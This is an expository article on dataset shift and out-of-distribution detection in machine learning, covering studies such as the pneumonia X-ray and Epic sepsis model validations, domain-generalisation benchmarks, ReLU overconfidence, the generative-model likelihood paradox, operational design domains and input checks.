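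Many shifts in medicine are reportedly of this kind, caused for example by changes in clinical procedures or in how a diagnosis is defined. It is less clear which kind dominates in other tabular data, such as credit records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that researchers had given little attention to shift in tabular data, although lenders and hospitals use such data widely.

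### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

The straight-line relationship in the ImageNet results is common. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models under a range of shifts and found that accuracy before a shift correlated strongly with accuracy after it on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and on the satellite and animal images in WILDS. The pattern held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training.

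A developer who expects such a shift can therefore usually pick the model with the best ordinary test score. The line also provides a fair way to judge training methods meant to make models robust. According to the line, an ImageNet model with 80% accuracy on the old test should get about 68.6% on the new one. A training method has protected such a model against the shift only if the model scores higher than that on the new test.

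*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends the finding to agreement, the share of cases on which two networks give the same answer. Developers can measure agreement without labels, so they may be able to use it to estimate accuracy on new, unlabeled cases.

The relationship is an observed pattern with exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for the tumour slides. The relationship can even reverse when models rely on coincidental features. Suppose one model distinguishes two kinds of bird by shape and is right 90% of the time anywhere, while another uses only the background, which matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training images. The second model scores five points higher on the ordinary test. If each kind of bird later appears equally often on both backgrounds, the second model drops to 50%, while the first stays at 90%.

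Wrong labels can have a similar effect. To fit them, a model has to use details unrelated to the answer, and these nuisance features may behave differently after a shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy labels and nuisance features together can make the correlation negative, and they proved a lower limit on the resulting error for linear classifiers.

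### Detecting pneumonia at a new hospital

In medicine, a model may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. They trained models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept those from Indiana University's network as an outside test. The table gives the ROC-AUC on patients who were not in the training data.

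| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The drop in ROC-AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana overstates how much accuracy the model trained on both hospitals lost, because it scored below 0.931 within each of the original hospitals. Its score on the combined test was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would give 0.861 on that test. The networks could easily learn to do this, because a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two.

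Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the prevalence. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall share with pneumonia at 5%. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the combined test. When they made it roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's score rose on the combined test but not in Indiana.

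Most of the apparent drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore comes from an inflated starting figure. Training on both hospitals also gave the highest score in Indiana, but the evidence for this is weak because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The drops between NIH and Mount Sinai, of 0.055 and 0.085, are based on far more cases and are statistically clear. Some of that loss may come from the labels, because different systems labelled the two hospitals' X-ray reports.

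### Predicting sepsis

Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, developed a model that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a ROC-AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 on almost 40,000 hospital stays, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's IHPI. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

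Dataset shift may have caused some of this gap, but the two tests also measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Excluding those scores made the task harder, because an order for antibiotics is strong evidence that a doctor suspects an infection. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. In other outside tests, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

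Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with ROC-AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Because all four sites had retrained the new version, the study can't separate the effect of local data from that of a better model.

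The new version still needed local adjustment. To find 60% of patients with sepsis, one site had to set its cut-off at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much such figures depend on the definition of sepsis used in the test. They retrained the second version in another health system and scored 198,494 visits without showing the results to clinicians. With the same model and the same patients, the ROC-AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. This range is almost as wide as that between Wong and colleagues'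 four sites.

The mix of patients mattered even more. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the ROC-AUC was only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because more than two-thirds of visits were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and the model could easily rank them as low risk. The two sites with the highest scores in Wong and colleagues' study also had many very short visits, so some of the difference between sites may reflect how easy their patients were to rank.

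### Does accuracy decline over time?

The evidence is mixed on whether models become less accurate through age alone. Dutta and colleagues trained their sepsis model on visits from January to May 2023, tested it unchanged on visits from March to August 2024, and found no decline in its weekly accuracy. That rules out a large change during those months, but the test began more than nine months after the training data ended, so it would not have shown an earlier drop.

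Koh and colleagues also list product and restaurant reviews among the datasets where a shift over time did not cause an appreciable drop in accuracy. But with satellite images, the gap between regions appeared only when the model classified images from later years, so a test of regions alone would have missed it.

Particular events can matter more than the passage of time. Koh and colleagues cite work in which a hospital's switch to a different medical records system reduced a model's accuracy, and they mention that COVID-19 changed the mix of chest X-rays. Retraining on a fixed schedule could come too late after such an event and may bring little benefit in quiet periods.

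### Training on several domains

If developers have data from several domains, they can try to teach a model what the domains have in common. Researchers call this domain generalisation when the model must work in a domain absent from the training data.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to train a model to use features whose relationship with the answer is the same in every domain. Suppose two domains each have equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of images in the first and 80% in the second. A water background should then multiply the odds of a waterbird by 19 in the first domain and by 4 in the second, so no single weight for the background is best in both. If the bird's shape indicates the right answer 90% of the time in both domains, it should multiply the odds by 9 in each.

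The usual version of IRM adds a penalty to the loss in each domain and minimises

sum over domains of [loss + c × (slope of the loss when all the outputs are scaled up or down)²]

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. If the last layer is already the best one for a domain, scaling its output slightly doesn't change the loss there, so the slope is zero. A model that uses the shape can have zero slope in both domains at once, but one that uses the background can't. IRM depends on the background matching at different rates in the two domains. If it matched 95% of the time in both, there would be no penalty for using it.

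A related method, CORAL, penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the last-layer features. This makes features from different domains more alike, which is similar to reducing the distance d in Ben-David and colleagues' limit. It doesn't guarantee that cases with similar features have the same correct answer.

Data augmentation changes the training examples instead of the loss. Developers add copies of their images with, for example, a different crop, brightness or blur, and keep the original labels. In the screening test, they could prepare for the scanner that adds 1 to every score by adding a copy of each patient's record with the score raised by 1. The best cut-off would then move from 1 to 1.5. This would raise the error rate on the old scanner from 15.9% to 18.8% and lower it on the new one from 26.1% to 18.8%.

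Training can prevent some of the loss if developers can guess what will change. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that training on artificially blurred images helps with real blurry photographs. They also cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on real satellite images.

### Ordinary training holds its own

Researchers had proposed many methods for domain generalisation but tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best methods across the datasets.

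Developers have no labelled cases from the domain where a method will be used, so a researcher who tunes the method's settings on the test domain gives it information it would not have in use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives later results for five of the datasets, with settings chosen on the training domains. One dataset tests whether a model trained on cartoons and other artwork can recognise objects in photographs. Average accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary training, 61.6% with IRM and 60.9% with group DRO, which trains for the worst group. Most of IRM's deficit came from one dataset, where it scored 33.9%, compared with 40.9% for ordinary training. Mixup, a form of augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels, averaged 63.4%.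 A method that simulates shift by repeatedly holding out some of the training domains averaged 63.6%.

Koh and colleagues found similar results on WILDS, using the same measures as before. For the comment data, the score is accuracy on the demographic group for which the model is least accurate.

| Task | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
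| Animals in photographs | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Completing computer code | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Toxic online comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The special training methods clearly helped only with the comments, where every group in the test data also appeared in training. That task required giving more influence to a known minority, which group DRO does. According to Koh and colleagues, CORAL and IRM improved results there only because the versions they tested also sampled the minority more often. For new hospitals, cameras and laboratory batches, the special methods rarely helped and sometimes made results much worse.

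One possible reason is that the penalty competes with the main task. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimising the loss and the penalty together can raise the error on the training domains, and that this extra error carries over to new ones. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training loss above its minimum. The very low IRM score on the cell images fits this explanation but could have other causes.

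IRM can also fail on the problem it was designed for. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) includes a test with a misleading feature whose correlation with the answer reverses in one domain. In that domain, accuracy was 21.1% with ordinary training, 21.5% with IRM, and 59.9% with the paper's own method.

Training on cases from the new domains worked much better. In the first WILDS table, the reference scores for cells, wheat and land use came from ordinary training on a mixture of old and new domains. On land use, this gave 48.6% accuracy in the worst region, while none of the methods trained only on earlier years exceeded 32.3%. Koh and colleagues typically replaced old examples with new ones, so the improvement came from more relevant data rather than a larger training set. This approach requires labelled cases from the place where the model will be used.

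### Pretraining and what fine-tuning can undo

Developers often start with a network that has been pretrained, meaning already trained on a large, general collection of data. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on examples for their own task. Broad pretraining can help with shift because more of the inputs in deployment will resemble data the network has already learned from. It can also provide features that a small dataset from one hospital would not teach. But it doesn't remove misleading features from the fine-tuning data. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks had all been pretrained on ImageNet, and those trained on data from both hospitals still benefited from differences between the hospitals.

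Fine-tuning can also damage useful features, according to *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). The paper compares fine-tuning the whole network with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer. Fine-tuning is more accurate on cases like those in the new training data, but it can be less accurate than linear probing after a large shift.

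A very small network shows how this happens. Suppose the right answer is y = x₁ + x₂, and the network computes

v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Pretraining has produced the ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the developers only need to find the last-layer weight, v = 1. But x₂ is always zero in their training data. Linear probing leaves b₁ and b₂ at 1 and sets v to 1, so the network also predicts correctly when x₂ is not zero.

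If the developers instead start with v = 0 and fine-tune everything in very small steps, v and b₁ both grow until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The weight b₂ doesn't change, because the data contain no information about x₂. The trained network computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong elsewhere. Starting from v = 3, it would end up computing about x₁ + 2.85x₂.

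The remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In this example, the loss is already zero after the first stage, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In the paper's experiments, this two-stage method was more accurate both on familiar data and after a shift.

### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model after deployment using the unlabelled cases it receives. A simple form adjusts the values inside the network so that their mean and variance on the new cases match those from training. In the screening test, this would undo the effect of the scanner that adds 1 to every score.

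The same adjustment does harm if the class frequencies change. Suppose the scanner is unchanged, but the hospital starts to screen the general population, of whom 1% are sick. The average score drops from 1 to 0.02, and the software wrongly raises every score by 0.98. At the old cut-off of 1, the share of healthy people who get false alarms rises from 15.9% to 49%. Small batches also cause errors. With 16 patients from the original population, the average score has a standard error of 0.35, so the adjustment would shift scores noticeably even when nothing had changed.

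Another form of test-time adaptation adjusts the model to make its predictions on the new cases more confident. This tends to move the boundary between the classes to a region with few cases, which works well if each class forms a separate cluster. In the screening test, the scores of healthy and sick patients overlap too much to leave such a gap, so the method could keep moving the cut-off until it gave every patient the same answer with high confidence.

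## Why are models confident on inputs outside their domain?

Training on several domains, or adapting a model during use, can help only if one of the model's possible answers is right for the new input. An out-of-domain input may have no right answer among them, or may contain no usable information. The model can still be highly confident because of how classifiers compute probabilities.

### A choice among known answers

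A classifier divides 100% of probability among its possible answers. The screening test has only two, so any probability it doesn't give to "sick" goes to "healthy". For a given prevalence, the split depends only on the ratio between the heights of the "sick" and "healthy" curves at that score. If a score became a million times rarer in both groups, the ratio would stay the same, and so would the probability. The probability measures how well one group explains the score relative to the other, not how well either explains it on its own. The softmax function has the same property, because its output depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give the first answer a probability of 88.1%, and so do logits of −998 and −1,000.

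Suppose a fault in the analyser produces a reading of 50. The log-odds of illness are 2 × 50 − 2 = 98, so the odds are e^98, or about 4 × 10^42 to 1. The model gives a probability of almost 1 that the patient is sick, although the reading contains no information about the patient. At 50, the "sick" curve has a height of about 2 × 10^−501 and the "healthy" curve a height of about 5 × 10^−544. Both are practically zero, but their ratio is enormous. For a faulty reading of −50, the model would give a probability of almost 1 that the patient is healthy.

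In this example, the model is least confident where it has the most data. The most common score in the training distribution is 1, halfway between the two means, and at that score the model gives each answer 50%. Scores further from 1 in either direction are rarer, and the model is more confident about them.

### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

The screening model's log-odds follow a straight line, so they grow without limit. A neural network can represent much more complicated functions, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks has the same problem. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof has four steps:

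1. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, with one set of linear functions in each.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it. After crossing a finite number of regions, it stays in the last one for good.
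3. In that region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. For almost every direction, one class has the highest rate, so its lead over every other class eventually grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax function turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 100%. With two classes, a lead of 6.9 is enough for 99.9%.

The theorem requires that no two classes in the same region have linear functions that are identical or differ only by a constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units, but not networks that are not piecewise linear, such as transformers, the type behind most large language models. The theorem also requires that inputs can grow without limit. An error can make a laboratory reading or a sum of money very large, but pixel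 brightness has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images.

The problem can also occur with images. Hein and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include dogs, horses and trucks. They then measured each network's average confidence on other images, including blurred random noise. For the last column, they changed each noise image slightly in the way that most increased the network's confidence.

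| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images from another dataset | Noise | Adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 65.4% (clothing) | 46.3% | 100% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 80.0% (house numbers) | 82.5% | 100% |

Each network had ten classes, so confidence spread evenly would have been 10% per class. Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but still far too high to identify them reliably. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted 78% of the house-number images.

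Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't remove the problem, because the largest logit's lead over the others still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues had more success by changing the training. They made half of each batch noise images and penalised high confidence on the most misleading variation of each one. This worked for images that looked very different from the training data. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence fell from 82.5% to 10% on noise and from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers, without more errors on ordinary test images. It didn't work for ordinary photographs of new kinds of objects, such as those in CIFAR-100, where average confidence stayed at 76.4%. The retrained networks also still reached 99.9% confidence when noise inputs were scaled up far enough, as the theorem predicts.

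High confidence far from the data is not inevitable for every type of model. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit as a sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

logit for class k = sum over training examples i of a_ki × e^(−γ × squared distance from x to xᵢ)

Here a_ki is the weight of example i for class k, and γ sets the width of the bumps. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are nearly equal. An RBF version of the screening test would output a probability of about 50% for a reading of 50. This avoids false certainty, but 50% is also the correct output for a real patient with a score of 1, so low confidence alone doesn't show whether a case is unfamiliar or familiar but ambiguous.

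### What makes an input out-of-domain?

An input can lie outside a model's domain because it shows a new kind of object, shows a known object in an unfamiliar form, or is invalid. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) discusses self-driving cars that encounter new types of vehicle. It also shows photographs of stop signs in harsh conditions, which a system trained on clearer images would have difficulty recognising.

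| Type of input | Example in the screening test | Is "sick" or "healthy" correct? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of object | A patient with a third condition | No | Give no answer, then collect examples and add a class |
| Known object in an unfamiliar form | A pregnant patient, if pregnancy changes the scores and nobody in the training data was pregnant | Yes | Collect examples, or exclude pregnant patients for now |
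| Invalid input | A faulty analyser or a score in the wrong unit | Yes, but the number received may not help to find it | Repeat the test or convert the unit |

An unfamiliar form of a known object can also count as dataset shift. For example, if pregnant patients start to arrive regularly, they change the deployment distribution. The developers can then retrain the model on labelled cases, whereas retraining it on readings from a broken analyser would be pointless.

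The same score can come from a data error or from several kinds of patient. Suppose a computer sends scores in a unit one-tenth the usual size, so a healthy patient's score of 0.4 arrives as 4. The model gives this patient a 99.8% probability of illness. But a score of 4 could also come from a pregnant patient, from someone with a third condition, or from one of the 2.3% of ordinary sick patients who score at least that high. The model doesn't receive the information needed to tell these cases apart and respond correctly.

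### Why data density isn't a reliable test

Developers could instead estimate how common an input is in the training data. They would train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs and not just their labels, and reject any input with a low density under that model. In the screening test, this would reject the reading of 50 but not a reading of 1.4 from a patient with a third condition, because 1.4 is very common in the training data.

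A model can assign higher density to out-of-domain images than to in-domain ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow converts an image into values from a simple distribution through reversible steps, so it can calculate the exact density it assigns to any image. This density is also called the image's likelihood.

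The reported likelihoods are in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to store each pixel value if the model were used to compress the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow needed an average of 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for house numbers. After training on pictures of clothing, it needed 2.96 bits for clothing and 1.83 for handwritten digits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.07 bits per value makes the density of a typical house number about 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

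Two other types of generative model gave the same ranking, and averaging five Glow models didn't change it. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihood, so the effect works in only one direction. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a ROC-AUC of 6.4% for recognising house numbers by their low likelihood under Glow. This means that when a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 image, the house number had the higher likelihood about 94% of the time.

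### Explanations for the likelihood paradox

Part of the explanation is that the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter more. Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent values, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest when every value is 0, but a random sample almost never falls near that point, and its density is typically lower by a factor of about e^1536. The region where samples usually fall is called the typical set.

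*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether a likelihood is typical of the training data, not just whether it is high enough. The paper also reports a case where this test cannot work, because a Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images much the same likelihoods as new faces. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports good results with a more general test of typicality and argues that a failed likelihood test doesn't prove that the generative model is badly calibrated.

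A model trained on images of clothing may give digits a higher likelihood than clothing, yet never generate digits. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can happen if the digits lie in a region with high density but very small volume. For example, if a region holds one millionth of the model's probability in one ten-millionth of the volume of the main part of the distribution, its density is ten times higher, but only one generated sample in a million comes from it. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they can fit in such a small volume. This would explain why the paradox appears when the out-of-domain images are simpler than the training images.

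Volume explains how the density can be high where there are no training data, but not why house numbers lie there. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the house numbers' lower variance. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution. In the example with 3,072 normal values, reducing each value's variation would raise the density in the same way. They also derived an approximate formula that predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers in a simplified version of Glow, whatever its parameter values. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, as the explanation implies.

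*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) showed that flows can give an image a high likelihood without recognising what it shows. Many of these networks repeatedly hide some of an image's pixels, in a checkerboard pattern for example, and predict them from the others. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph, so a network can predict them well whatever the photograph shows. Kirichenko and colleagues could train flows to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one, so the networks were able to tell them apart, but ordinary training didn't make them do so. Detection improved when the researchers changed the architecture or trained the flows on features that describe an image's content.

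These explanations are compatible, and Kamkari and colleagues call theirs complementary to that of Kirichenko and colleagues. However, *Resultant* (2024) describes the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved. It notes, for example, that differences in image complexity cannot explain failures between datasets of similar complexity.

A better generative model would not fully solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that densities depend on how the data are represented. In the screening test, the density of healthy patients' scores is 0.40 at a score of 0 and 0.24 at −1. If the laboratory records e^x instead of the score x, these values become 1 and 0.37, and their densities become 0.40 and 0.66. The patient who scored −1 now appears more typical than the one who scored 0. Using a density threshold therefore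 implicitly assumes that a particular representation is the right one.

A likelihood ratio avoids this problem. It divides the density of an input under the training distribution by its density under the distribution of foreign inputs, and a change of representation affects both densities equally. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) explains that this ratio is the best possible test in theory, but that developers rarely know the distribution of foreign inputs. Using the training density alone amounts to assuming that foreign inputs are spread evenly over all possible values.

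The paradox is much less common in tables of ordinary measurements. Kim and colleagues compared a normalizing flow with 13 other detection methods on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average ROC-AUC, at 0.86, and the paradox rarely occurred. They attribute this to the smaller number of values per case and the weaker correlations between them. However, they count a result as paradoxical only if most of the other methods do clearly better. On one dataset, the flow ranked unusual cases worse than chance, but this didn't count because most of the other methods did too. Density can therefore be a useful check for a hospital's laboratory results, but given the results for images, it could fail on the hospital's scans.

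### Defining where a model may operate

A confident answer to a reading of 50 is also an engineering failure, because the system let that input reach the model. Engineers can reduce such failures by deciding in advance which conditions the system must handle and preventing its use in others.

The makers of automated vehicles specify the conditions a car is designed to drive in, called its operational design domain. A car whose domain is motorways in daylight and good weather might not be safe in a city or in snow. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes defining such domains for AI systems in general, including their application, users and data sources. She compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements, not vehicles in general. She argues that assessors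 cannot evaluate a general-purpose model's risks without a defined domain, because the model has too many possible uses.

For the screening test, a useful definition might cover:

- the patients, such as adults who are not pregnant and have no known condition that affects the score;
- the sample, including how staff collect and store it;
- the equipment, including the approved analysers and when staff must recalibrate them;
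- the input, including its unit and permitted range;
- the use, such as deciding who needs a follow-up examination but not who needs treatment.

A wider domain gives a system more ways to fail. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) compares a cleaning robot in a flat with one in a park. The park robot also has to handle weather, seasons and uneven ground. A narrower domain makes a system less useful, but gives developers fewer conditions to cover with data and tests.

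The system also needs a way to recognise when it has left its domain. The National Academies describe a car that uses satellite positioning to check that it is on a motorway, and cameras to check for darkness, fog and rain. If a machine-learning model interprets the camera images, the check itself will sometimes be wrong. The National Academies advise developers to train such a model on examples of all the ways the system could leave its domain. Developers must then set the model's detection threshold so that it catches almost every departure without too many false alarms.

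### Checking the inputs

Ordinary software can enforce some of the domain's limits before the model receives an input. A format check tests whether the input has the right structure, such as one number with an approved unit. A range check compares the number with fixed limits. A plausibility check compares it with other information, such as the patient's earlier results.

| Check in the screening test | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
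|---|---|---|
| Format: one finite number, with the unit stated | A missing score, or a score labelled with the wrong unit | A reading of 50 |
| Range: between −4 and 6 | Readings of 8 or 50 | A healthy patient's 0.4 that arrives as 4 |
| Plausibility: no more than 2 points from last week's score | A score of 4 after a score of 0.5 | A patient with a third condition who scores 1.4 both times |

The range check wrongly rejects only about 3 in 100,000 patients from the training distribution who have valid readings. Limits of −1 and 3 would catch more errors but would reject 16% of these patients. When the check rejects a reading, the software should ask for a new measurement. If it instead replaced 50 with the upper limit of 6, the model would still be more than 99.99% confident that the patient was sick.

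A range check can fail on NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false, so a check that rejects scores below −4 or above 6 would let NaN through. A program that labels patients as sick only if their score exceeds 1 would then label a patient whose score is NaN as healthy. Khlaaf mentions a case in which a NaN error caused uncontrolled acceleration. It is safer to accept a score only if the software confirms that it is a finite number between the limits.

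### Why images and free text are harder to check

A range check is useful for a laboratory score because the number means something by itself, unlike the value of a single pixel. Each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image can be anything from 0 to 255, so a picture of a cat, a chest X-ray and random noise can all pass. Software can also check an image's size, file type and brightness, and sometimes a label stating which part of the body it shows, but it can't tell from these properties whether a chest X-ray really shows a chest. Recognising a chest depends on patterns across many pixels, so it usually requires another machine-learning model, which can also be wrong.

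Free text has the same problem. A program can limit a message's length or reject certain characters, but a question within the model's domain and one outside it may use almost the same words. For example, "What is the usual dose for an adult?" is within the domain of a model built for adult medicine, but "What is the usual dose for a child?" is not.

A learned check can also miss unfamiliar inputs if its network hasn't learned the features that set them apart. According to the National Academies, a classifier learns only the features it needs to distinguish its training classes. Suppose a model learned to tell cars from lorries by length alone. Its internal values would then be the same for a car and a horse-drawn carriage of equal length, so a detector that used only those values could not tell them apart. Training on more varied data makes this less likely, but nobody can guarantee that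 the data vary in every way that will matter later.

The National Academies also point out that new objects can appear inside a correctly defined domain, such as a new type of vehicle on a motorway on a clear day. They recommend that each machine-learning component have its own detector for new kinds of input. But developers can test such a detector only on examples they already have, and they cannot check before deployment whether these resemble the new inputs that will appear later. The rest of the system therefore has to allow for missed cases and uncertain answers. For example, if a car's cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and get a better view before it gets close.

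## Can unfamiliar inputs and shifts be detected?

Format and range checks miss many out-of-domain inputs, so developers often add statistical detectors. Some check each input separately, and others check whether a stream of inputs has changed. In the screening test, a score of 1.5 is ordinary for one patient. But if the next 100 patients average 1.5 instead of 1, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 1,000 times. A single faulty reading of 50 is obvious by itself but moves the average of 10,000 scores by only 0.005, which is well within the usual variation.

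### Scores for single inputs

A detector for single inputs gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Four common scores use values that a trained neural network already produces.

The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs uses the network's confidence, which is the highest probability the network gives to any class. The detector flags inputs with low confidence, so it misses those that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

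The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities:

energy = −ln(e^(logit 1) + e^(logit 2) + … + e^(logit K))

The detector flags inputs with high energy. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) explains that energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of −998 and −1,000, but the first pair has an energy of −2.1 and the second has an energy of 997.9.

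But ordinary training doesn't control this level, because the log loss depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the screening model computes a "sick" logit of 2x − 2 and a "healthy" logit of 0. A faulty reading of 50 then has an energy of −98, far lower than the −0.7 of an ordinary score of 1, so the detector accepts it. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* describes a remedy in which developers train the network further, penalising high energy on ordinary inputs and low energy on out-of-domain ones.

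The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the values that enter its last layer. The developers compute the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around these averages. For an input with features z, the score is

smallest value over all classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

A difference counts for more in directions where the training examples vary little. If the patient's score is the only feature, a score of 50 has a squared distance of 2,304 from the nearest class average. A patient with a third condition who scores 1.4 has a squared distance of only 0.36, so this detector misses that patient.

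A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an input's features are from those of similar training examples, such as the tenth closest. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, but it has to store the features of many training examples and search them for every new input.

### Near and far unfamiliar classes

OpenOOD is a standard benchmark for such detectors. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods on images from classes the classifier never learned. "Near" classes resemble the training classes, and "far" ones differ more. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near images show other everyday objects, and the far ones show digits, textures and scenes. The table gives the ROC-AUC in percent, where 50 is no better than guessing.

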